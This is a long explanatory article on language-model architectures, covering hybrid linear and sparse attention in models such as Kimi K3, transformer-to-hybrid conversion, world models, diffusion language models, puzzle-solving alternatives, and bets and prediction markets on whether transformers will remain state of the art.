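| 93 with full attention | 93 GiB | 93 GiB |
| 93 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 116 GiB | 23 GiB |
| 69 linear, 24 with full attention (as in K3) | 24 GiB | 24 GiB |
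| 69 linear, 24 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (as in K3.1 Pro) | 30 GiB | 6 GiB |

Nearly all of the 6 GiB in the last row is indexer keys, and the selected positions account for only 48 MiB. In a design like this, making attention more selective would hardly reduce the total.

This is also a reason to combine sparse and linear attention. Sparse attention in all 93 layers of K3.1 Pro would need 93 indexers, but 69 of the layers use linear attention and don't need one. The OneRec team instead reduced the computation by scoring blocks of b tokens, which divides the number of scores by b, though that number still grows quadratically with sequence length.

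A small selection usually seems to be enough. In one of the OneRec team's models, the best possible choice of blocks covered about 4% of a 128,000-token text but captured about 82% of the model's attention during generation. However, the team's sparse models did worse at finding the most frequent words in a text, which requires counting every word. K3.1 Pro may also be weaker on such tasks, unless its linear layers can keep count.

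### Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

Other large hybrids use similar proportions but different mechanisms. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, about 75% of layers have no growing cache, almost the same share as in K3. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses Mamba-2, the share is 80%.

It isn't clear how much the choice of linear layer matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses Moonshot's layer, Kimi Delta Attention, at the same three-to-one ratio. It reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. Cerruti and colleagues at ETH Zurich also found the lowest loss with Kimi Delta Attention, in models of 350 million parameters.

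Mamba-2 has no delta rule. When Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to reverse a string, recall the partners of given items and keep track of stacks, Mamba-2 failed at all three. Yet NVIDIA built its flagship hybrid on it. Presumably the attention layers in a large hybrid do most of the exact recall, so the linear layers don't need to be especially good at it. If so, the case for hybrids depends less on the delta rule than Moonshot's papers suggest.

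### Turning a transformer into a hybrid

Conversion avoids much of the expense of testing a new architecture, because a developer can start with a transformer that has already been through pre-training and replace some of its layers. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, describe a method called FlashMorph, which they developed partly at ByteDance. It has four stages:

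1. Each attention layer gets a linear twin that starts from the same learned matrices. The original model stays frozen while the twins learn to reproduce the outputs of its attention layers.
2. The method then chooses which layers will keep full attention. Each layer's output becomes α × (attention) + (1 − α) × (linear), with every α starting at 1. Training adjusts only these α values, on long documents with hidden passkeys that the model has to recover. A penalty on the sum of the α values pushes layers towards the linear twin unless that changes the model's behaviour too much. The layers with the highest α keep full attention.
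3. The resulting hybrid learns to match the original model's next-token probabilities, with all its parameters free to change.
4. It trains on longer texts in the ordinary way.

The second stage is hard because the layers depend on each other. There are about 94 million ways to choose which nine layers of a 36-layer model keep attention, too many to train them all. Lan and colleagues needed 20 million tokens to choose, while PostNAS, an earlier method, needed 50 billion.

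Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved the procedure in November in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*. Instead of blends of the two layer types, FlashMorph2 samples actual hybrids during the search and lets their parameters adapt. It raised the average RULER score by 2.42 points over FlashMorph and took 0.72 to 3.57 hours of processor time to choose layers in models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

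Some conversions need far less training still. According to *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, a method called LoLCATs converted models of up to 405 billion parameters with 40 million training tokens and changed less than 0.2% of the parameters. The converted models beat other efficient models, but that doesn't show that they matched the originals. LoLCATs also kept no full-attention layers and used a combination of linear attention and sliding windows instead. The converted Llama models that Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested had almost no ability to find an item in a long text, so converting a model with very little training may remove what full attention is good for.

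Conversion lets a developer train a transformer as usual, then convert a copy to a hybrid and discard the copy if it performs poorly. Trying a hybrid this way takes only a small part of the compute needed for a full pre-training run, which makes a gradual change much more plausible than a sudden one.

But because the hybrid is trained to imitate the original, conversion mainly makes processing long texts more efficient, rather than delivering the higher quality that Zhang and colleagues report for a hybrid trained from scratch. Most of the comparisons also used small models. FlashMorph2's main tests used models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and they don't show whether a much larger converted model would still perform well through months of reinforcement learning.

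A hybrid also needs software that can run it. Zhang and colleagues call their layers a "drop-in replacement" that needs no change to existing caching. But in July 2026, before K3's weights came out, the vLLM team was still working with Moonshot, NVIDIA and AMD on the final integration. Some of that work concerned K3's size and its other new components, so it is hard to say how much was due to linear attention. Once such software exists, the next developer can use it without repeating the work.

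If turning a good transformer into a decent hybrid takes little compute, developers also have less need to pre-train hybrids. They could then keep using full attention in the models they pre-train, even if it disappears from the models people use.

### How much of K3's progress comes from linear attention

Moonshot reports that K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over its predecessor, Kimi K2. *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's technical report, credits the combination of Kimi Delta Attention, attention residuals (which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers), a mixture of experts that uses only 16 of 896 experts for each token, and refinements to the training recipe and data. The report's summary gives no separate figure for linear attention.

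Smaller experiments suggest that linear attention's share may be modest. In the Moonshot runs described above, replacing full attention with linear attention in three of every four layers reduced perplexity from 5.77 to 5.65, which is about 0.02 in loss. Bae and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter hybrid with separate layers had a loss 0.015 lower than full attention when trained on the same number of tokens. Adding a mixture of experts to the full-attention model reduced loss by 0.094, about six times as much, though it also nearly quadrupled the total parameters. K2 already had a mixture of experts, so the comparison doesn't carry over directly to K3, but it does show that other changes can easily matter more than the choice of attention.

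The best argument for linear layers is therefore still efficiency. A developer who can offer million-token texts with a quarter of the cache only needs the model to be as good as one with full attention.

K3 is encouraging but not conclusive evidence on that point. Moonshot acknowledged at release that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap can't count against hybrids, because nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows what architecture the leaders have or how much more computation went into them.

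K3's results on long tasks bear more directly on Sun's worry that large hybrids fail at multi-step reasoning. By Moonshot's own figures, K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42.0% and Fable 5 scored 35.0%. A serious weakness in combining facts over many steps ought to have lowered K3's scores on these tests. Better data could still be masking a smaller weakness, which only a comparison with a K3 trained with full attention throughout would reveal. Moonshot has published no such model, and training one at this size would be extremely expensive.

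The ratio of linear to attention layers has also barely changed. Moonshot used about three linear layers for each attention layer in October 2025 and still does in K3.1 Pro, and its own small runs got worse with a higher ratio. Moonshot kept all 24 attention layers in K3.1 Pro but made them sparse, so its newest model has no full attention. If hybrids were gradually replacing attention, the number of attention layers should have fallen.

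## The case for a different kind of system

Hybrids need less computing power than transformers to process long texts, but they learn in the same way. The model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, practises on tasks its developer has chosen, and stops learning when the developer releases it. Some well-known researchers think models trained this way will lack certain abilities however much they are scaled up, whatever kind of attention they use.

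Before he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." The remark appears in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online publication Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His opinion carries some weight because he helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that was an early demonstration of what scaling could do.

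### What scaling might leave out

People can learn from little experience. A learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates how little experience people need, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move. Waymo's system also isn't a language model, so the example is evidence against current machine learning in general rather than against the transformer.

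People also keep learning on the job. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, once expected that enough reinforcement learning would produce human-level AI in 2025. He now thinks the basic problem is that models stop learning once they leave the laboratory. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of an interview with Tworek and his co-founder Rohan Anil, explains why he finds the existing remedies inadequate. A model can use new information in its prompt, but loses it when the session ends or the software compresses the text. A developer can instead update the parameters with new data, but this takes a lot of data and computation and may destroy skills the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

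LeCun puts more emphasis on predicting the results of actions, which lets an agent compare several actions before taking any of them. In a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he says language systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He proposes a world model, a system trained to predict how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Fortune traces many current efforts to build world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

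### Architecture or training

Most of these complaints are about training. The attention formula doesn't require developers to freeze a model's parameters at release. Developers do it because updating the parameters is expensive and risky, and hybrids have the same problem. Tworek and Anil want to build learning into the architecture, but they don't think the next design has to abandon the transformer. LeCun objects mainly to what language models learn to predict. Sutskever doesn't name a replacement in his remark.

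Anil, who helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini, has one objection to the architecture itself. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and a hundred, so a hard problem gets no more steps in one pass than an easy one. Reasoning models work around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token brings another pass through the network. Anil regards this as a slow patch because the model has to produce the tokens one at a time. The chains of look-ups that Ye and colleagues studied show that the limit is real in theory. Anil also says that a design that can't run efficiently on real hardware has no practical value, however good it is in theory.

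### JEPA and the robot arm

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. Despite the word "architecture" in its name, JEPA is mostly a training method. The model learns to predict an abstract representation of the missing part of a video, rather than its pixels. This representation can keep the path of a moving object and leave out details such as the position of every leaf on a tree, which a model that predicts pixels has to guess.

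Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest test of the idea on robots, which they carried out at Meta with LeCun. In simplified form, training minimises

error = ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where y is a video clip and x is the same clip with patches removed. The encoder E turns x into vectors, the predictor P estimates the vectors for the missing patches, and a second encoder Ē supplies the targets. The error is the sum of the absolute differences. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.3, 0.7), the error is 0.3.

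Giving every clip the same vector would reduce this error to zero. To prevent that, training sets Ē's parameters to a slowly moving average of E's rather than adjusting them to reduce the error.

The team trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The predictor uses the current frame and a proposed movement to predict the representation of the next frame. To plan, the software samples 800 movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to a picture of the goal. It then samples more movements similar to those. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement and the process starts over.

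The arms were in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, and the figures below are averages over ten trials in each. Octo is a model that learns by imitating robot demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

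Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, which plans by generating video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. Each attempt involved 18 movements, so planning took 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos also never completed a pick-and-place task. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting every visual detail wastes computation, at least in planning.

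The result is much weaker evidence that the system understands the physical world. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For pick-and-place tasks, they also gave the model two pictures of intermediate goals, so people had already done part of the planning. Errors build up as the model predicts further ahead, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

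V-JEPA 2 is also a transformer. Its encoder and both predictors use attention, and it needs an attached language model to answer questions about videos. If JEPA succeeds, it could replace next-token prediction without replacing the transformer.

Later results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May gave theoretical support for JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in a study published on 29 October that a small model with suitable data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it would weaken the case for size alone, though a better internal representation would still have to improve performance on tasks people want done.

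LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion on this prospect, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said not to expect a product within months because the company is starting with fundamental research. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and is now AMI's head of world models, still described a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The best public evidence for AMI's approach therefore remains the robot work done at Meta.

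World models don't have to follow LeCun's design. World Labs, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li's company, released one in September that generates images, video and 3D scenes, which is the approach LeCun rejects. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" whose performance improves with more training computation, which seems very similar to the scaling LeCun wants to get away from.

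### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes in a different order from most language models. It starts with a passage in which every token is masked and predicts all the missing tokens at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and runs again on the partly completed text. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* gives the example of a 2,000-token answer that takes 64 such steps instead of 2,000.

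A model that chooses several tokens in the same step can't base one choice on another. If a sentence could mention either New York or Los Angeles, a model that chooses both words of the name at once may write "New Angeles". Using more steps reduces such errors but also reduces the speed advantage.

As a compromise, most large diffusion models now divide the text into blocks, write the blocks from left to right, and fill in the tokens of each block in parallel. This also lets them reuse a key-value cache for the finished blocks. These models are usually transformers. LLaDA, a well-known example, uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 without the rule that stops a token from attending to later ones.

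The main objection has been that diffusion takes too much computation to train. A widely cited 2025 study found that it needed about 16 times as much as ordinary training to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues at Cornell and Amazon tested this by training about 1,700 models with up to roughly 2 billion parameters (*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026).

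Part of the gap came from the scoring. The older method averaged over random orders of filling in the text, although real systems fill in the most confident tokens first. When Wang and colleagues scored their own models in the older way, the multiple was 17.8. When they scored the same models in the order that real systems use, it fell to 12.8. Writing in blocks, and dividing the network into one part that reads finished text and another that fills in the new block, lowered it further:

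| Tokens filled in parallel | Training computation, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 times |
| Block of 32 | 7.8 times |
| Block of 16 | 6.3 times |
| Block of 8 | 4.6 times |
| Block of 4 | 3.0 times |

The penalty shrinks as the blocks get smaller and the model becomes more like an ordinary one, which predicts one token at a time. Developers still use blocks of 4 to 32 tokens because ordinary generation leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, and filling in several tokens at once puts that capacity to use.

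Wang and colleagues cite open-weight diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models of similar accuracy, and commercial systems claimed to be up to 10 times as fast. Whether that justifies the extra training depends on how much people use the model. If costs follow computation and speed exactly, a diffusion model with a block of 16 and a speed gain of 2.5 times costs 60% less to run but adds 5.3 times the original cost of training. The savings cover that extra cost only if running the ordinary model would have cost about nine times as much as training it. A popular product could reach that level of use, but an experiment probably wouldn't.

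*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that companies now use diffusion models with billions of parameters in production. The advantage of these models is speed, but their parameters are just as fixed after release as an ordinary model's, and they need more computation to learn from the same kind of text. They therefore do little to address LeCun's or Tworek's complaints.

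### BDH-CQ and the cheap puzzle solver

BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, departs further from the standard design. Its makers call it "post-transformer", although the BDH layers it comes from use a form of linear attention. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill, which is the first ability the critics think is missing.

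The system works in two stages:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

In the first stage, the system reads the demonstrations one at a time and updates a memory. In the second, it loads the new grid into a workspace and uses the memory to revise the workspace repeatedly. It produces an answer from the workspace only after these revisions, so it reasons in internal numbers rather than written words. With more revision, its score rose from 21% at the lowest setting to 29.5% at the highest. Repeated revision directly addresses Anil's complaint about fixed depth, because the same layers can run as many times as the problem requires.

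Pathway's model, which has only 150 million parameters, solved 118 of the 400 puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts allowed at each. The best general models do far better. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. Those scores come from puzzles the foundation doesn't publish, while Pathway used the public set, so the real gap may be larger.

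Pathway says BDH-CQ costs $0.0007 per puzzle, while Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.52, roughly 740 times as much. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model that scored 34.2% on its low setting. After OpenAI cut Luna's price in July, it cost about 11 times as much as BDH-CQ.

Even that comparison is rough. Pathway counted only the cost of renting a chip, while a list price also has to cover the seller's other costs and profit. Engdahl and colleagues also give a figure of $0.00265 per puzzle for a run with the same score, which would reduce the cost advantage over Luna to about threefold. BDH-CQ was also trained on puzzles of this type, including private ones, whereas Luna can do other kinds of task, such as writing emails.

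The outside checks are better than usual for a company's claim, though not fully independent. Researchers from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters, but they are also co-authors of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, says he replicated the result, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. Nobody outside Pathway can rebuild the system, because the company keeps the exact update rules secret.

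The paper gives unusually detailed results on where the model fails. When the demonstrations showed two to four bars sorted by height, the model could usually sort five, but with eight it got only 1 of 24 answers right. In a separate run, adding one demonstration with eight bars raised the score from 0 to 13 of 24. The model could move a pattern to a marked place every time, but when it also had to swap two colours, it failed all 72 tests. On another set of puzzles with three test grids each, it solved 78% of the grids, but it solved all three in only about 60% of the puzzles. If it had worked out the rule, it would probably have solved all three or none.

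In an interview in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". BDH-CQ doesn't yet provide the alternative, because its parameters stay fixed while it solves puzzles and the tests don't show it carrying a lesson from one puzzle to the next. A transformer can also pick up a rule from examples in its prompt. Pathway says early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters follow the same scaling pattern as transformers, but the paper gives no figures for them and no results on language.

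### Companies with less to show

Tworek and Anil founded Core Automation to build a system that keeps learning from its users without forgetting what it knew. In their August interview, they listed requirements for the system but did not describe a working model. They want it to learn from small amounts of data and have stable long-term memory, and they want pre-training and reinforcement learning to be designed as one process. Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has also publicly offered an argument but not a working alternative.

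Accelerated Understanding, founded by the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar and the engineer Benedikt Jenik, has built a model without a transformer. It uses neural operators, which learn to turn one physical field into another, such as today's temperatures across a region into tomorrow's. The company says its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times what leading language models usually accept, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

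The comparison with language models is misleading. A cube with 10,000 points per side and five measurements at each point contains 5 trillion numbers, and neighbouring points in a physical field tend to be similar, unlike neighbouring words. The company hasn't made a language model and doesn't claim to have. Anandkumar has a good record in weather prediction from her time at Nvidia, but the launch report includes no accuracy figures for the new model.

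Investors are interested in AI for physical problems. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, offered Anandkumar and Jenik a combined 35% stake to join. They declined, and Prometheus then raised $12 billion in June 2026. That funding reflects investors' hopes and is weak evidence of which architecture will work.

### What current models have already done

The obvious reply is that scaling keeps succeeding at tasks it was expected to fail. ARC-AGI-1 was meant to reward learning from a few examples instead of memorised knowledge, and general models now score close to the maximum. The best models scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, when it came out in March 2025, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% within a year.

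ARC-AGI-3 is even closer to what the critics have in mind. It puts a model into small, unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the model has to work out the goal by trying actions and seeing what happens. In March 2026 the best score was about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9% with context-management software designed by OpenAI. That software accounts for part of the 99.9%, but 62.7% is still an enormous improvement in six months.

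No alternative has matched these models on general language tasks. Diffusion models come closest, but Wang and colleagues cite comparisons with ordinary models of similar accuracy, not the leading ones. The leading developers can also adopt any of the critics' ideas that work. Google DeepMind, for example, announced plans for large generative world models at the start of 2025, according to Transformer.

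This reply defends scaling better than it defends the transformer. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's architecture, so its scores can't show which design produced them.

### How the critics answer

LeCun agrees that language models are becoming very good at writing code and will have many uses, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). The ARC games take place on simple grids, so results on them don't refute his claim about the physical world. They do weaken the case that a language model can't learn to predict the effects of its actions.

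Tworek has a better answer, which is that researchers choose an ability, train for it, and then test something similar. Scores rise, but users bring vague problems and new combinations that nobody prepared for. When the model fails, it relies on people to collect the failures and retrain it. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores fits this account because it came from a series of new models, not from one model improving with practice.

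Some users also report the gap he describes between scores and usefulness. In December 2026, the commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model, was more intelligent but had gone backwards on "many forms of usefulness". That is one person's impression, though Zvi tests every major release.

Astra had to work out each game for itself, so the claim that current models can't learn from little experience now looks too strong. The claim that they don't keep what they learn is much better supported. Playing a game doesn't change Astra's parameters, and a longer prompt only delays the loss of what it learned. But a method for updating parameters safely might work just as well in a transformer, in which case Tworek would be right about the problem, but solving it wouldn't require a new architecture.

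## Bets, forecasts and the tests that would decide

In 2022 two computer scientists, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle, then at Harvard, bet that one would. Rush, then at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, took the other side. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the outcome, quotes the bet's one-sentence proposition, which doesn't define "Transformer-like", list the benchmarks or cover the case where a leading model's architecture is secret.

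### What Frankle and Rush expected

In a conversation with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, Rush gave two reasons for taking the bet. He was interested in S4, a state-space model that came before Mamba and was doing well on some tasks. He had also written a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that nothing important in the core design was different. He wondered whether that would still be true after another five years.

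Even then he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Training a very large model means planning years ahead, so he expected developers to avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also thought the hardware lottery could get worse, with chip makers building for the transformer because it already dominates. He bet against the transformer anyway because he hoped that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a university lab with a small budget, could invent something radically new.

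That hope has held up better than the bet. Gu later created Mamba with Tri Dao, and NVIDIA's largest hybrid model now has four Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer.

Frankle, by then chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, was still confident two years later. The full title of his podcast interview with Unsupervised Learning, *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle* (2024), includes the phrase "Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely". According to an automated summary by TubeGraph, he argued that science makes occasional leaps and then consolidates, so a sudden replacement for the transformer would break the historical pattern. He also left open whether transformers are better than the recurrent networks they replaced or have just received more research.

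Frankle will probably win his bet with Rush, which was still open in early December 2026. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformer among the top ten models on major benchmarks. Several top models have undisclosed architectures, so the survey can show only that none of the ten was known to be a non-transformer. But Rush could not claim a win on that uncertainty alone.

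### Why the forecasts disagree

Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) is almost the same question as the bet and has the same end date. The forecast was 98% in a copy from 22 November 2025. The Manifold market was at 64% in a copy from 19 April 2026.

New information in those five months can't explain most of the gap, because the gap already existed. An earlier 2025 copy from Metaculus shows 90%, while Manifold had 56% in August 2025. The titles don't explain the gap either. Metaculus's "Transformer models" is, if anything, narrower than Manifold's "Transformer-like", so Metaculus should have had the lower number.

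Thin participation is a more likely cause. A trader who bought "yes" at 64% would make 56% in less than nine months if Frankle won, so anyone who believed the Metaculus figure had a good reason to buy, but hardly anyone was trading. Between August and April the number of traders rose from 126 to 129, and total trading rose by about 2,000 units of play money, on a site that offers newcomers 1,000. The Metaculus figure came from only 19 people, so a few newcomers or changes of mind could have moved it a long way. In October 2024 it was 72%, from 13 forecasters.

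Traders may also have worried about how the judges would settle the bet. Suppose a trader is 98% sure that Frankle wins on a loose reading of "Transformer-like", but sees a one-in-three chance that the judges choose a strict reading that excludes the leading model. The right price is then two-thirds of 98%, or about 65%. One trader complained that the bet's page gave no details, and another asked about hybrids such as Jamba. Rush reportedly told a third that a mixture of experts counts if the experts are transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion models, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle.

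Other markets show how much the wording matters:

- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* accepted anything "recognizable as a transformer with modifications" and settled close calls in the transformer's favour. It stood at 97% in December 2025.
- Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* asks for either a non-transformer or a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components by the end of 2026. The model must also be much better in some important respect and roughly equal to ordinary models at most tasks. That stood at 27% in April 2026.
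- Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15% in April 2026, but only six people had traded on it.

One model could satisfy the first two at once. A hybrid like Kimi K3 is recognisable as a modified transformer and arguably also a significant fusion.

### Three definitions, four models

A definition could require that most layers use full attention, that most use any form of attention, or only that the model descends from the transformer. The table applies each version to three large hybrids and to GPT-6 Astra, whose architecture OpenAI hasn't disclosed. It counts only the layers that move information between positions.

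| Model | Most layers use full attention | Most layers use any attention | Descends from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No (24 of 93) | Yes, if linear attention counts | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | No (0 of 93) | Yes, if linear attention counts | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | No (12 of 60) | No (12 of 60) | Arguably |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |

The middle column is the least stable. K3 and Nemotron both rely mainly on fixed-size memories, but they get opposite verdicts because Moonshot's memory layers belong to the linear-attention family and NVIDIA's belong to the state-space family. That distinction is thin, because linear attention, linear recurrent networks and state-space models share the same basic mathematics, according to Michael Poli, a researcher on alternatives to attention (Lambert 2023, *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI*). If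 linear attention doesn't count, K3 and K3.1 Pro fail too.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* defines "transformer" unusually carefully, but it still counts linear attention as attention and excludes Mamba. A hybrid of attention and Mamba qualifies only if more than half of the parameters used to mix information between tokens are in attention. For Nemotron to qualify, each of its 12 attention layers would need more than four times as many parameters as each of its 48 Mamba layers.

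When outsiders can't tell what architecture a model uses, that market relies on the developer's description. Gemini 3 Pro would qualify, because Google calls it "transformer-based". OpenAI's published descriptions of Astra don't use either label, so the rule doesn't settle whether it qualifies.

The definition by descent in the last column has a different weakness, because it could still count a model as a transformer when no attention was left. Nemotron alternates mixing steps with feed-forward steps as a transformer does, but its Mamba layers came from separate research on state-space models. Dao told Lambert in 2023 that models with new kinds of layers might still go by the name "Transformer".

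So Frankle could win even if the forecast of a gradual move to hybrids comes true. The bet mainly tests the third forecast, that something quite different takes over, and only up to the end of 2026.

### Tests that would separate the forecasts

A better test would be to train a transformer and a hybrid at frontier scale with the same data, computation and later training. Developers have published matched runs only at smaller sizes. If the transformer forecast is right, hybrids should start to fall behind as size increases, which MiniMax says happened to its own. If the hybrid forecast is right, they should keep up while costing less to run.

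The comparison should also include scores for different kinds of words, not only the average. In theory, recurrent layers help with state tracking, or following something that changes through a text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the two designs one token at a time. Ai2, an American research institute, reports that its Olmo Hybrid has its largest advantage on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on words that depend on keeping track of events, such as pronouns, where the model must work out which person is meant. The advantage almost disappears when the next word repeats something already in the text. A hybrid could therefore have a better average score and still be no better at copying a file name.

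Runs at several sizes would reveal something that one large run can't. Researchers often find that loss falls with training computation C roughly as

L = L₀ + A · C^(−α)

where L₀ is a floor, A sets the starting level and α sets how quickly loss falls. On a suitable logarithmic plot this is a straight line with slope −α. Dao told Lambert that different architectures generally have the same slope and differ only in their offset, and that only data quality seems to change the slope. With the same slope and floor, a design that saves half the computation at one size saves half at every size.

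A different slope would matter far more. Suppose α is 0.050 for a transformer and 0.055 for a rival, with A and L₀ equal. To match a transformer trained with a million units of computation, the rival needs about 3.5 times less computation. At a trillion units, it needs about 12 times less. An advantage that grows like that would be hard to ignore and would support a sudden replacement, whereas a constant saving fits a gradual change better. But Dao was speaking in 2023, and small runs may miss problems that appear at scale.

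Long tasks test recall and state tracking together. A model working on a large program for several days has to reproduce exact names from much earlier and keep track of what it has since changed. If fixed-size memories lose too much, the hybrid should fall further behind as the job gets longer. People who expect a different kind of system would instead check, for example, whether the hundredth similar job goes better than the first because the system has kept what it learned. Current benchmarks usually can't measure this because they start each task afresh.

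Cost per completed task matters more to a buyer than cost per token, and a hybrid that is cheaper per token can be more expensive per completed task. In an invented example, a transformer costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so a completed task costs $5. A hybrid costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so a completed task costs $4. If every failure costs another $3 in checking and repairs, the totals rise to $5.75 for the transformer and $7 for the hybrid, because the transformer fails once for every four successes and the hybrid once for every success. A fair test would need the developer's actual costs, not list prices.

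Adoption by a leading closed developer would be persuasive, because it would be risking an expensive training run and would have seen comparisons that outsiders haven't. This may already have happened without outsiders knowing, so the useful evidence would be a statement of how many layers use each mechanism. A closed model that safely updated its own parameters after release would support the third forecast, whatever mechanisms its layers used.

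### Could AI systems find the next architecture sooner?

AI systems can already improve parts of the training process. Dubach describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests score them. One piece of Gemini's training software ran 23% faster as a result, which cut total training time by 1%, so that software accounted for only about 5% of training time. The improvement benefited the design Google was already using. Similar systems could write the software that alternative designs lack, but they could just as easily widen the transformer's lead.

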